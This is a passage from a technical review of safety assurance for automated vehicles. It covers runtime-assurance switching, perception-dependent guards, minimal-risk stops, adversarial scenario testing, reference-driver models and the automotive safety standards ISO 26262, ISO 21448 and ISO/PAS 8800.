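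The trusted channel has to take over while there is still room to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) formalises this with two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy all the safety constraints. Recoverable states are a subset of these, and from any of them the trusted channel can keep the system within that subset. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

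The switch must hand control to the trusted channel if the learned channel could otherwise make recovery impossible before the next check. For example, if the trusted channel brakes at 4 m/s² and the obstacle is stationary, a vehicle travelling at speed v needs v²/8 metres to stop, which is 28.1 metres at 15 m/s. If the switch checks ten times a second and the learned channel can accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle could travel another 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 28.9 metres to stop, so the switch must act when less than 30.4 metres remain. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the threshold rises by 4.6 metres.

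**Switching back.** In the traditional design, the trusted channel never gives control back after taking over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. In a car, one alarm would then end the trip. Their version returns control to the learned channel and can also retrain it.

The extra margin that the RSS version requires before switching back isn't enough if the learned planner still cannot detect the obstacle. Once the trusted channel has slowed the vehicle to 5 m/s, stopping takes only 3.1 metres, so the vehicle easily passes the distance test. The learned planner would then accelerate, the switch would return control to the trusted channel, and the cycle would repeat as the vehicle approached the obstacle. The vehicle would stop in time, but the repeated braking could cause a rear-end collision. The switch should therefore also require evidence that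 the original problem has been resolved, for example that the learned planner's proposed path now avoids the obstacle.

A weak trusted channel also limits how long the learned planner can keep control. If the trusted channel could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the 28.1 metres would fall to 14.1. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a design for mobile robots that computes the recoverable region for current conditions during operation and switches among several trusted controllers to enlarge it. The design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a learned controller that imitated demonstrations.

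Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that compute safe trajectories during operation and can revert to the latest at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace prior verification of the backup, so the backup can also be a neural network. In the paper's case study, neural networks prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

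For a car, though, "recoverable" depends on assumptions about other drivers. Approaching a green light at 15 m/s counts as recoverable only because cross traffic is supposed to stop. The van can make the state unrecoverable even if the learned planner makes no mistake, in which case the Simplex proof no longer applies. The trusted channel should still brake hard enough to meet the earlier limit on impact speed.

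### Guards that need learned perception

The switch also depends on locating the van correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that this is the main difficulty in guarding a self-driving car. A guard needs information about how things move and about what is around the vehicle now. Engineers can write down how things move, including braking distances and reaction times, and check the planner's actions with conventional software. But the model of the vehicle's surroundings usually comes from learned perception, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

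Some vehicles avoid this problem. An unmanned aircraft that only has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can check its position with conventional navigation, and a shuttle on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of their guards so that engineers can verify them.

A car in mixed traffic can also have a conventional guard, such as automatic emergency braking that reacts to any object ahead. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections, the kind the van would cause. A guard with learned perception could detect more hazards and respond less abruptly, but it would need assurance as well.

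They propose three ways to reduce this dependence.

The guard can differ from the system it guards by having its own sensors, or its own perception software trained on different data. It can also do a simpler job, such as drawing a generous safety box around every object without classifying it. If the two systems failed independently, the probability of both failing at once would be the product of their individual failure probabilities.

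Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call this multiplication simplistic. Some scenes are hard for any perception system, and no feasible test can show that failures are fully independent. Shared failures, as in the earlier glare example, can remove most of the benefit. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2024 seminar where experts warned against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar. They also considered settling disagreements between a monitor and a learned component an open problem.

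A car could have layered defences like those of a nuclear plant, which has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. In the car, a learned safety system could sit between the learned planner and conventional emergency braking. If the planner classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment, but the middle layer could change lanes earlier.

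This weakens the requirement on learned perception. If the middle layer fails, the vehicle stops abruptly instead of crashing, so that layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. This holds only for hazards that the last layer can handle without learned perception.

For the van, a conventional last layer could use radar or lidar to track any fast object approaching from the side, but it could not predict early on whether the van would stop. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s and the van's stop line is 4 metres from the ego vehicle's path. If the layer reacts only once the van would need to brake at more than 8 m/s² to stop at the line, the van is by then 14 metres from the line and 18 metres from the crossing point. If the ego vehicle is also 18 metres from that point and brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, it would reach the van's path at about 7.5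 m/s. The last layer would halve the impact speed but might not prevent the collision.

**Very small operating domains.** The third remedy gives each of the micro-ODDs described earlier its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, forward radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, the guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to detect hazards further ahead and slow the vehicle. A detector chooses the guard for the current conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector may be simple enough to work without machine learning, or with learned components simple enough to trust.

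That is plausible for domains defined by position, temperature or light level. It is much less plausible for "an officer is directing traffic", which the vehicle needs learned perception to recognise. Small domains also don't help when a driver breaks a rule without any change in the domain, as the van does.

The three remedies therefore remove the circularity for a stationary vehicle ahead, which a conventional guard can detect, but only reduce it for the van. Testing and partly independent sensors have to support the remaining claim that perception detects crossing vehicles early enough.

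### When stopping adds danger

The last two responses in the table aim for a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, the risk may still be high, even if every alternative is worse. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle stops without analysing its surroundings. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, identify the hidden assumption that the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

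**In a live lane.** A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop behind a stationary car when travelling at 15 m/s, and 120 metres at 30 m/s. Stopping in lane may therefore be tolerable on a city street but dangerous just after a bend on a highway. Kröger and Brettin give high priority to getting a car that has stopped in a highway lane back into traffic or onto the shoulder. Moving the car is also risky, because a faulty car may swerve, the remote operator may lose the connection, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move off.

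In earlier work that they summarise, the acceptability of a stopped position depends partly on how quickly someone resolves it. Suppose a car stopped in the lane has a 0.1% chance per minute of being hit, compared with 0.005% at the roadside. If help takes 20 minutes, moving to the roadside reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.1%, so the move is worthwhile if it has less than a 1.9% chance of causing an equally bad crash. If the problem will clear in one minute, that limit drops to about 0.1%, and staying in the lane may be safer.

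After a collision, moving even a short distance can be the worst choice, because someone may be under the car. Tandon and colleagues list a case in which an automated vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first.

**Blocking emergency vehicles.** The choice of stopping place has to include the effect on other people. A vehicle that counts only its own crash risk may judge the space in front of a fire station a good place to stop. In July 2026, the head of the US road-safety regulator wrote to the industry about driverless vehicles that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and called the failure to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" (Shepardson, 2026, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*). A stopped vehicle that can still move safely also needs a way to clear the road when a firefighter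 asks. Remote assistance can provide this, but according to Tandon and colleagues it adds delay and gives responders extra work when seconds matter.

**Many vehicles at once.** A lost network connection, a power cut or a storm can stop a whole fleet, whereas random faults stop vehicles one at a time. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of one San Francisco neighbourhood. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the same city. Remote help is also scarcest at such times. If 100 vehicles need advice at once and each occupies one of ten operators for three minutes, the last vehicle waits half an hour for its advice to be completed.

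A fallback should not depend on the service whose loss triggers it. A vehicle that loses its connection could use its own sensors to finish crossing the junction and find a kerb. Operators can also withdraw vehicles gradually before a forecast storm, so that the vehicles don't all look for a place to stop at the same time.

Kröger and Brettin propose a stricter rule, that the operational design domain should exclude any stretch of road where the vehicle could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive there normally. This could exclude a long bridge without a shoulder. The rule is sensible for foreseeable failures, but it may remove the only route between two parts of a city.

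### People who exploit a cautious vehicle

People who know that a vehicle always yields can also break an assumption deliberately to get ahead of it. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, suggest that some drivers may become "combative" towards automated cars if those cars become known for strictly putting safety first.

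Their planner merges from a ramp onto a main road in simulation. A neural network estimates how aggressive and attentive each driver is from that driver's recent motion. The planner then simulates possible futures and chooses whether to merge, give way or adjust its speed. They tested it against three versions of the driver approaching on the main road:

| Driver on the main road | Ego vehicle's response |
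| --- | --- |
| Normal | Merges in front after 11.9 seconds |
| Aggressive from the start | Gives way and merges behind after 12.9 seconds |
| Normal, then aggressive from 3 seconds | Accelerates to merge in front, then gives way and brakes rapidly to a stop near the end of the merging zone |

In the third case, the driver sped up to close the gap. The planner handled this because it updated its estimate of the driver at every decision. In 100 random traffic scenarios, it had no safety violations when it ran at least 16 rounds of simulation per decision. A version that assumed every driver was normal did worse, and its average score fell when it had more time to plan. A simple rule-based driver also had no safety violations, but it took the longest to merge.

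The evidence about exploitation comes from a single simulated encounter, because the 100 scenarios varied how aggressive drivers were but never had a driver turn aggressive partway through. The planner was also far too slow for a real car. Each round took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop processor, so each decision in the three test cases, which used 150 rounds, would take about 30 seconds. The network also predicted near-collisions poorly because its training data contained none, so Arbabi and colleagues had to add a penalty to keep the planner away from them.

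This response succeeds, but it still rewards the aggressive driver, who goes first while the ego vehicle stops with little of the ramp left. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle would then need about nine seconds and 86 metres to reach the other car's earlier speed of 18.5 m/s.

The vehicle can make exploitation less rewarding for such drivers by braking only as much as safety requires and moving off again promptly, but it can't deter them by threatening to crash. Video recordings could also help the police act against repeat offenders, though they would do little about a pedestrian who steps out as a prank.

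Later work adds more possible triggers. Kröger and Brettin list violent interference by occupants, cyberattacks and other road users' violations among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to understand human gestures and spoken instructions. This would help firefighters, but it would also give pranksters a new way to stop or redirect a car.

Severe responses are the most attractive ones to trigger deliberately because their effects last longest. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes driving from a minimal risk condition. If someone could trigger that condition by jumping in front of the car for two seconds, the car might block the street for several minutes. The car should brake for the person, drive on once the road is clear, and enter a minimal risk condition only when it can no longer drive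 safely.

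## How is behaviour outside the assumptions tested?

A car with ranked traffic rules, a monitor and a fallback can still brake too late for a van that runs a red light, or stay stopped long after the van has gone. Vans run red lights too rarely for testers to check the car's response simply by driving it in ordinary traffic.

### What mileage can prove

If the car fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when p × n reaches 3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

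Developers who want to show that a car crashes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with red-light runners need 3,000 such encounters without a crash. At the earlier figure of one red-light runner per 10,000 junction crossings, that takes 30 million crossings. With two sets of traffic lights per kilometre, this is 15 million kilometres, or about two years for 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day. If one crash occurs, the developers need about 4,700 encounters instead.

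Fatal accidents are rarer still, at about one per million hours of human driving according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. They calculate that a car would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it matches this rate, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Both distances are too short for 95% confidence, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 37% chance of driving a million hours (about 30 million miles) without a fatal accident. Under the 3/n bound, 95% confidence requires three times the distance in each case, with no fatal accidents.

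Waymo's 200 million miles exceed the lower of the tripled figures, but the fleet drove them with more than one version of its software. Some evidence from earlier versions still applies, because a new planner doesn't alter the brakes or what the cameras can see, but mileage alone doesn't show how much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are too strict when they argue that changing even one line of the planning code means starting the testing again because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. The total also includes miles on empty roads, where there are no other road users to break a rule.

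### Breaking one assumption in steps

Testers can create violations instead of waiting for them. To see whether performance degrades gracefully, they can proceed as follows:

1. Choose one assumption, such as "cross traffic stops at red", and keep the others true.
2. Violate it in steps, from slightly to severely.
3. Repeat each step many times with small variations, such as the van's colour or the daylight.
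4. Record the impact speed, how hard the car braked, whether it stayed on the road, and how soon it drove on.
5. Compare the results at each step with the required limit.

For the van, each step can be a different distance from the van's path. The limits below come from the red-light requirement described earlier, for an approach at 15 m/s on a dry road. The three cars are invented.

| Step | Limit | Car A: passes | Car B: collapses | Car C: doesn't recover |
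| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | No collision | No collision | No collision | No collision |
| 20 m | 5.0 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 15 m | 10.2 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 13.6 m/s | 13.2 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 13.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 15.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
| Drives on after the 25 m test | Within 5 s | After 3 s | After 3 s | Still stopped after 60 s |

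Car B brakes normally at 20 metres and not at all at 15, perhaps because its detector loses vans that are partly outside the image. Its average impact speed over the five distances is 9.7 m/s, compared with an average limit of 8.8 m/s. A tester who looked only at averages might conclude that its brakes were slightly weak. Further tests between 15 and 20 metres would show the distance at which braking fails.

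Tests of mild violations also need a limit on how strongly the car reacts, so that an emergency stop for a van that only creeps over its line counts as a failure.

A learned planner may brake in one run and not in the next, so testers have to repeat each test. If they vary the runs at random and the car stays within the limit in all 300, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit in less than 1% of such cases. Testing five distances this way takes 1,500 runs, which is practical only in simulation.

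*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to create such runs from real sensor data. Drivers act out an encounter on a closed track, with lines that they must not cross. Engineers then change the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording until the situation requires urgent action. One recording of a van could supply all five distances. For encounters too dangerous or impractical to stage, Waymo simulates the sensor data as well.

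Repeating identical runs adds little information. When Waymo ran its whole test set about ten times with the same software, the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5%, so the repeats were far from independent trials.

The same graded method works for other assumptions. For example, a test can make the car ahead brake at 8 m/s², then 10, then 12. Waymo also reran its full set with simulated light fog, and repeating it with thicker fog would make that a graded test too.

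### Where the rule-breakers come from

Recorded traffic provides the most realistic examples of rule-breaking. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a lorry that failed to stop at a stop sign. In simulation, Waymo's software predicted that the lorry would enter the Waymo vehicle's lane and braked fully, slowing from 44 to 31 mph. But recordings contain few such events. According to *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), this scarcity also limits generative models that learn from recorded traffic.

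Engineers can write scenarios by hand to fill the gaps. Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, manoeuvres, signals and road layouts, discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, and compare the rest with crash databases. This produced more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck, and in another, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing and enters the car's path.

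This set still did not cover 106 (25%) of the 419 simulated collisions that Waymo reviewed. According to simulation, the 419 collisions would have followed another road user's surprising action if the safety driver had not taken over. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

Software can also search for failures. A genetic algorithm starts with random sequences of manoeuvres for the surrounding vehicles, keeps the most dangerous ones and recombines them. It fixes each sequence before the run, so the surrounding vehicles cannot respond to the ego vehicle. Vehicles controlled by reinforcement learning can respond, because they choose their manoeuvres during the run.

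*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) trains three surrounding vehicles to encircle the ego vehicle together. They learn this within 15 minutes in a simplified environment, then move to the MetaDrive simulator, where a script takes over whenever one of them gets close. The scripts follow patterns from real crashes, such as changing into the ego vehicle's lane and then braking.

Liang and Zheng set two limits on the surrounding vehicles: they should not collide with any vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and they should stay on the road. A vehicle about to break either limit brakes, but it may be going too fast to stop in time, and some surrounding vehicles did hit each other.

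One study tested a rule-based driver and a learned driver on seven types of road with two to four lanes. The rule-based driver committed a safety violation in 9–35% of runs and the learned driver in 19–46%. The learned driver did worse in every setting, possibly because its training had included few such situations.

The violations included multi-vehicle crashes and abnormal driving. In one run the ego vehicle reversed in its lane, and in another it drove off the road to avoid a collision. In a third run it failed to recover, as car C did, and stayed put until time ran out, although the vehicle ahead had long since driven away.

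Liang and Zheng report that their method caused up to 136.2% more violations than surrounding vehicles that learned separately. The largest increase was at T-junctions, where the rate was 11.1% compared with 4.7%. At merges the two rates were nearly the same. Averaged over the seven road types with four lanes, their method caused violations in 11.4% of runs, compared with 7.1% for separate learning, 2.0% for the genetic algorithm and 1.9% for random manoeuvres. The genetic algorithm therefore did little better than random manoeuvres within its budget of 200 runs.

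Other generators search for particular violations. *ROMAN* (2026) uses a language model to weight traffic-law violations by severity and frequency. Of the methods compared, only ROMAN produced a violation of every clause in the laws it was given.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In one crash that Liang and Zheng report, the ego vehicle changed lanes to avoid a car that was cutting in. That car followed it into the new lane, while two others blocked the remaining space. The run counts as a violation, although it is unclear whether any driver could have avoided the crash.

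*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) quotes a UN proposal requiring that a system cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. To decide whether a collision was preventable, testers can replay the encounter with a reference driver, a model of how a careful person would respond. The crash counts against the system only if the reference driver avoids it. If both crash, testers can still check whether the system braked enough to reduce the impact.

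Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this check to crashes from four scenario generators. Their own, CARS, repeatedly selects the vehicle best placed to threaten the ego vehicle. A model trained on recorded traffic proposes that vehicle's movements, and reinforcement learning then makes them more threatening. The table uses one of the UN's reference drivers:

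| Generator | Crashes that the reference driver avoids | Time steps with implausible motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

More than nine in ten of the crashes STRIVE produced were unavoidable for the reference driver, so counting crashes would be a poor way to assess the system under test. With CARS, the reference driver avoided 88.7% of the crashes, but that figure is probably too high. The attacking vehicle adapts to the system under test during the original run but repeats the same path against the reference driver, which may escape only because the attacker can no longer respond.

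The threshold for implausible motion is also debatable. Any acceleration or braking above 7 m/s² counts as implausible, but many cars can brake harder than that on a dry road.

The result also depends on the choice of reference driver. Xiao and colleagues tried three models on the CARS crashes. All three avoided 73.8% of the crashes, only one or two avoided another 24%, and the remaining 2.2% were not avoided by any of them. On recorded German roundabouts, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5% of crashes, partly because it can brake but cannot steer.

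### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping and includes two reference drivers as guidance. When another vehicle cuts in, the simpler model responds in these steps:

1. It notices the cut-in when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It spends 0.4 seconds assessing the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it starts to brake.
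3. It brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds.
4. Its braking reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds.

If the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and a car at 15 m/s cuts in ahead, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the regulation's model brakes, and by another 9.5 metres before their speeds match. A crash was therefore preventable if the gap was more than 21 metres when the model detected the cut-in; with a smaller gap, the model would have crashed too.

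*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the human driver avoided it by braking. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

The simpler model reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them and crashed in three. Across all 34, its median delay relative to the human was half a second. In the three crashes, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, but the model's reaction time is the same however sudden the cut-in is. A system that crashed in the same way could be excused even though ordinary drivers had avoided the crash.

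The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, had no crashes. It predicts where the other vehicle is going and brakes in proportion to the threat. Xiao and colleagues used it for the main results above. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. It once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. It may therefore classify as preventable some crashes that a careful person could not have prevented.

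The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the researchers selected near-crashes, in which the driver by definition avoided a crash. But only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so this selection probably explains little of the difference.

Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that humans cannot, so the simpler model is better as a minimum than as a target. Neither model covers the case of the van, because the regulation applies them only to vehicles that cut in, leave the lane or brake ahead.

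### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), also covers crossing traffic. It represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no real driver does all the time.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driver model whose response time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It reacts sooner to a van that suddenly appears at full speed than to one whose failure to slow down becomes clear gradually. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and its braking builds up more than twice as fast as in the UN's simpler model. In the cut-in example, with the same 1.15-second delay, it would need a gap of 19 metres, compared with 21 for the UN model.

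It can also swerve, with a sideways acceleration of up to 6.4 m/s². The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result. Real drivers have to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the standard stricter.

Scanlon and colleagues compared the model with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each, the simulated car had to respond to someone else's surprising action:

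| | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The injury result is somewhat stronger, because Waymo's software reduced the risk more than the reference driver did in all 16 cases. Both results come from Waymo's own software, simulator and reference model.

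Waymo also uses the reference driver to decide whether a new release is ready. Kusano and colleagues divide the 13,000 scenarios into 35 groups, such as one for vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the reference driver, so good results with cars cannot offset bad results with cyclists. The software met this standard for San Francisco and Phoenix, but the standard depends on the reference driver's response times, which Waymo chose. It gave the reference driver faster responses in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily hurt.

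The 13,000 scenarios can't be used to estimate a crash rate, even with the 3/n rule, because Waymo chose them for variety rather than in proportion to how often they occur. Waymo also avoids adding many scenarios that the reference driver always or never survives, because those cannot separate good responses from bad ones.

The comparison doesn't test how Waymo's car drove before the conflict began, because the reference driver starts with the car's speed and position. If the car approaches a blind junction too fast, the reference driver does too. If both then crash, the test would classify the crash as unavoidable. Testers need a separate limit on approach speed to detect this mistake.

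Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer reference driver, ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues criticise earlier models for covering only particular scenarios or single aspects of a response, such as its timing. A unified model could make it easier to judge responses to a cut-in and to a red-light runner by the same standard.

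### Can simulated tests be trusted?

Vehicles trained to cause trouble may behave in ways no human driver would. Liang and Zheng asked five experienced testers to rate the realism of their scenarios, and the median rating was above 4 out of 5 for every road type. The testers gave low ratings to a car that stopped suddenly for no visible reason and to one that seemed to block the ego vehicle on purpose. The second car behaved this way because the limits meant to keep the vehicles realistic made it brake behind a crash.

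The van driver's motives don't matter in the graded van test, because the car only has to respond to a path and speed that real vans produce. An unrealistic encounter can also reveal a real defect, such as the car reversing in a live lane. But developers have limited time, so they should first fix failures that plausible traffic can trigger.

Scenario generators can help by starting from recorded traffic, as *KG-ASG* (2026) does. *KG-ASG* also requires its scenarios to be consistent with rules. If this means that every vehicle must obey traffic law, the generator will never produce a vehicle that breaks it, such as the van.

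How people react to the automated car is harder to simulate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that correctly predicts one planner's accident rate. Developers then install a new planner that, very rarely, confuses human drivers with an odd action and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may never become confused, so the simulator could miss the problem even though it was accurate for the old planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the planner.

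That conclusion is convincing for long interactions such as merging, where each driver responds to the other for several seconds. It matters less for the van, whose driver has little time to respond in the last second or two. But Waymo's tests don't account for how the driver behind reacts or estimate the risk of someone hitting the car after it brakes or swerves, so a planner that brakes too readily could look safer than it is.

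Waymo checks part of its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far forward as the real one, meaning it brakes no better. These tests give good evidence about sensors, delays and brakes, but none about how people react, because the dummies don't react. That evidence has to come from driving on real roads.

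Developers may also tune a system to tests they know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a learned model does well on familiar examples and poorly on new ones. A planner could learn to brake for vans at 20, 15 and 10 metres and still fail at 17.

Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set of tests because it lets engineers compare one release with the next. If a search tool picks new scenarios for each release, a change in the score may come from the scenarios instead of the software. Waymo therefore runs such searches separately and adds new cases from the road to the fixed set.

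Testers can combine the two approaches by using the fixed set for comparisons and drawing new distances and speeds at random for the final decision. They can also withhold a set from the developers, as the York method does for learned components. New tests need not take much work to create. Xiao and colleagues used their attacking vehicle against two other planners without retraining it, and the reference driver could still avoid 86–88% of the resulting crashes.

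Even with a fixed test set, the score can be misleading. One Waymo release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the release before it. Engineers examined the runs and found that the new software braked earlier and harder, while the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it despite the higher collision count.

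## What do standards and laws require?

Waymo chose both the reference driver and the pass mark that it used to judge its new release safe enough. Standards and laws partly limit this freedom. Three questions apply to each of these rules when a vehicle relies on an assumption such as "cross traffic stops at red". Must developers declare the assumption? Must they specify what the vehicle does when the assumption fails? Must anyone test that behaviour?

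### ISO 26262: malfunctions

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the vehicle, such as a software bug that switches off the brakes. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and by controllability (how easily people can avert the harm). Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Hazards below A are classed as QM ("quality management") and need no special safety measures.

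ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of the ego vehicle, so it doesn't require developers to plan for a van that runs a red light. It would cover a fault that disables the detector just as the van arrives.

Even for malfunctions, the standard fits learned components badly. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that it assumes every component has a complete specification. Giving more weight to strongly recommended methods, they calculated that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods still work without one. If a specification exists but engineers cannot interpret the component's inner workings, nearly all the testing methods still work, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural network that detects vans usually lacks a complete specification and has inner workings that engineers cannot interpret.

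### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It applies when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Developers must look for conditions that can trigger a hazard, including foreseeable behaviour by other people. The van is an example, because red-light running is foreseeable and a planner that expects cross traffic to stop may respond too late.

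According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, if a hazard could injure someone and people cannot always avert it, the standard requires developers to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. They may base the criterion on one of several principles, for example that the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks. They then turn the criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. The standard lets developers decide how the vehicle responds.

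Abbaspour and colleagues mainly argue that developers wrongly treat QM components as harmless. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but its perception system places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car follows a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

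They rate this hazard S2 for severity (severe injuries), E2 for exposure (low) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable). ISO 26262 then gives QM, but under ISO 21448 the same severity and controllability require a risk assessment. The ratings for other exposures show how much the QM result depends on the situation being rare and on having a driver:

| Exposure, at severity S2 | Normally controllable (C2) | Difficult or impossible to control (C3) |
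| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (E2) | QM | A |
| Medium (E3) | A | B |
| High (E4) | B | C |

The same hazard would probably rate A in a driverless taxi, where nobody can take the wheel. The argument is therefore strongest for driver assistance, though it also applies to driverless vehicles when a hazard is rare or mild enough to rate QM. The argument rests on one worked case, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume the remaining risk is too high without calculating it.

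### ISO/PAS 8800: components that use AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the other two standards when an AI model contributes to a safety risk. Developers must base the model's safety requirements partly on a definition of its inputs, so they in effect declare some of its assumptions. They must also link each safety requirement to data requirements, monitor the system in operation, respond to unacceptable risks and reapprove any modified version before release.

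Abbaspour and colleagues apply this to the motorway feature, using illustrative figures. The perception component must be right at least 99% of the time about whether the car is inside its operational design domain, and wrong no more than once in ten hours. The second limit is far stricter. At five checks a second, ten hours contain 180,000 checks, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors.

They also specify what happens when the component becomes unsure, which is more than the standard itself does:

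- If its confidence falls below 0.80 at any moment, the system alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
- If its confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the system limits its speed and alerts the driver.
- If its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, it slows to 10 km/h or less until it has recalibrated.

The first two rules overlap, and if both refer to the same score, it is unclear which response applies below 0.75. The third could be dangerous on a motorway, where a car at 10 km/h is almost as hazardous as a stationary one. Writing a response for each failed assumption is good practice, but the responses also need testing in traffic.

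Laws may not adopt the requirement to re-approve modified models. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UN group that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, which would avoid a new approval for each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would make updates faster, but Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining can make a monitor less useful, which is a reason to keep testing each version.

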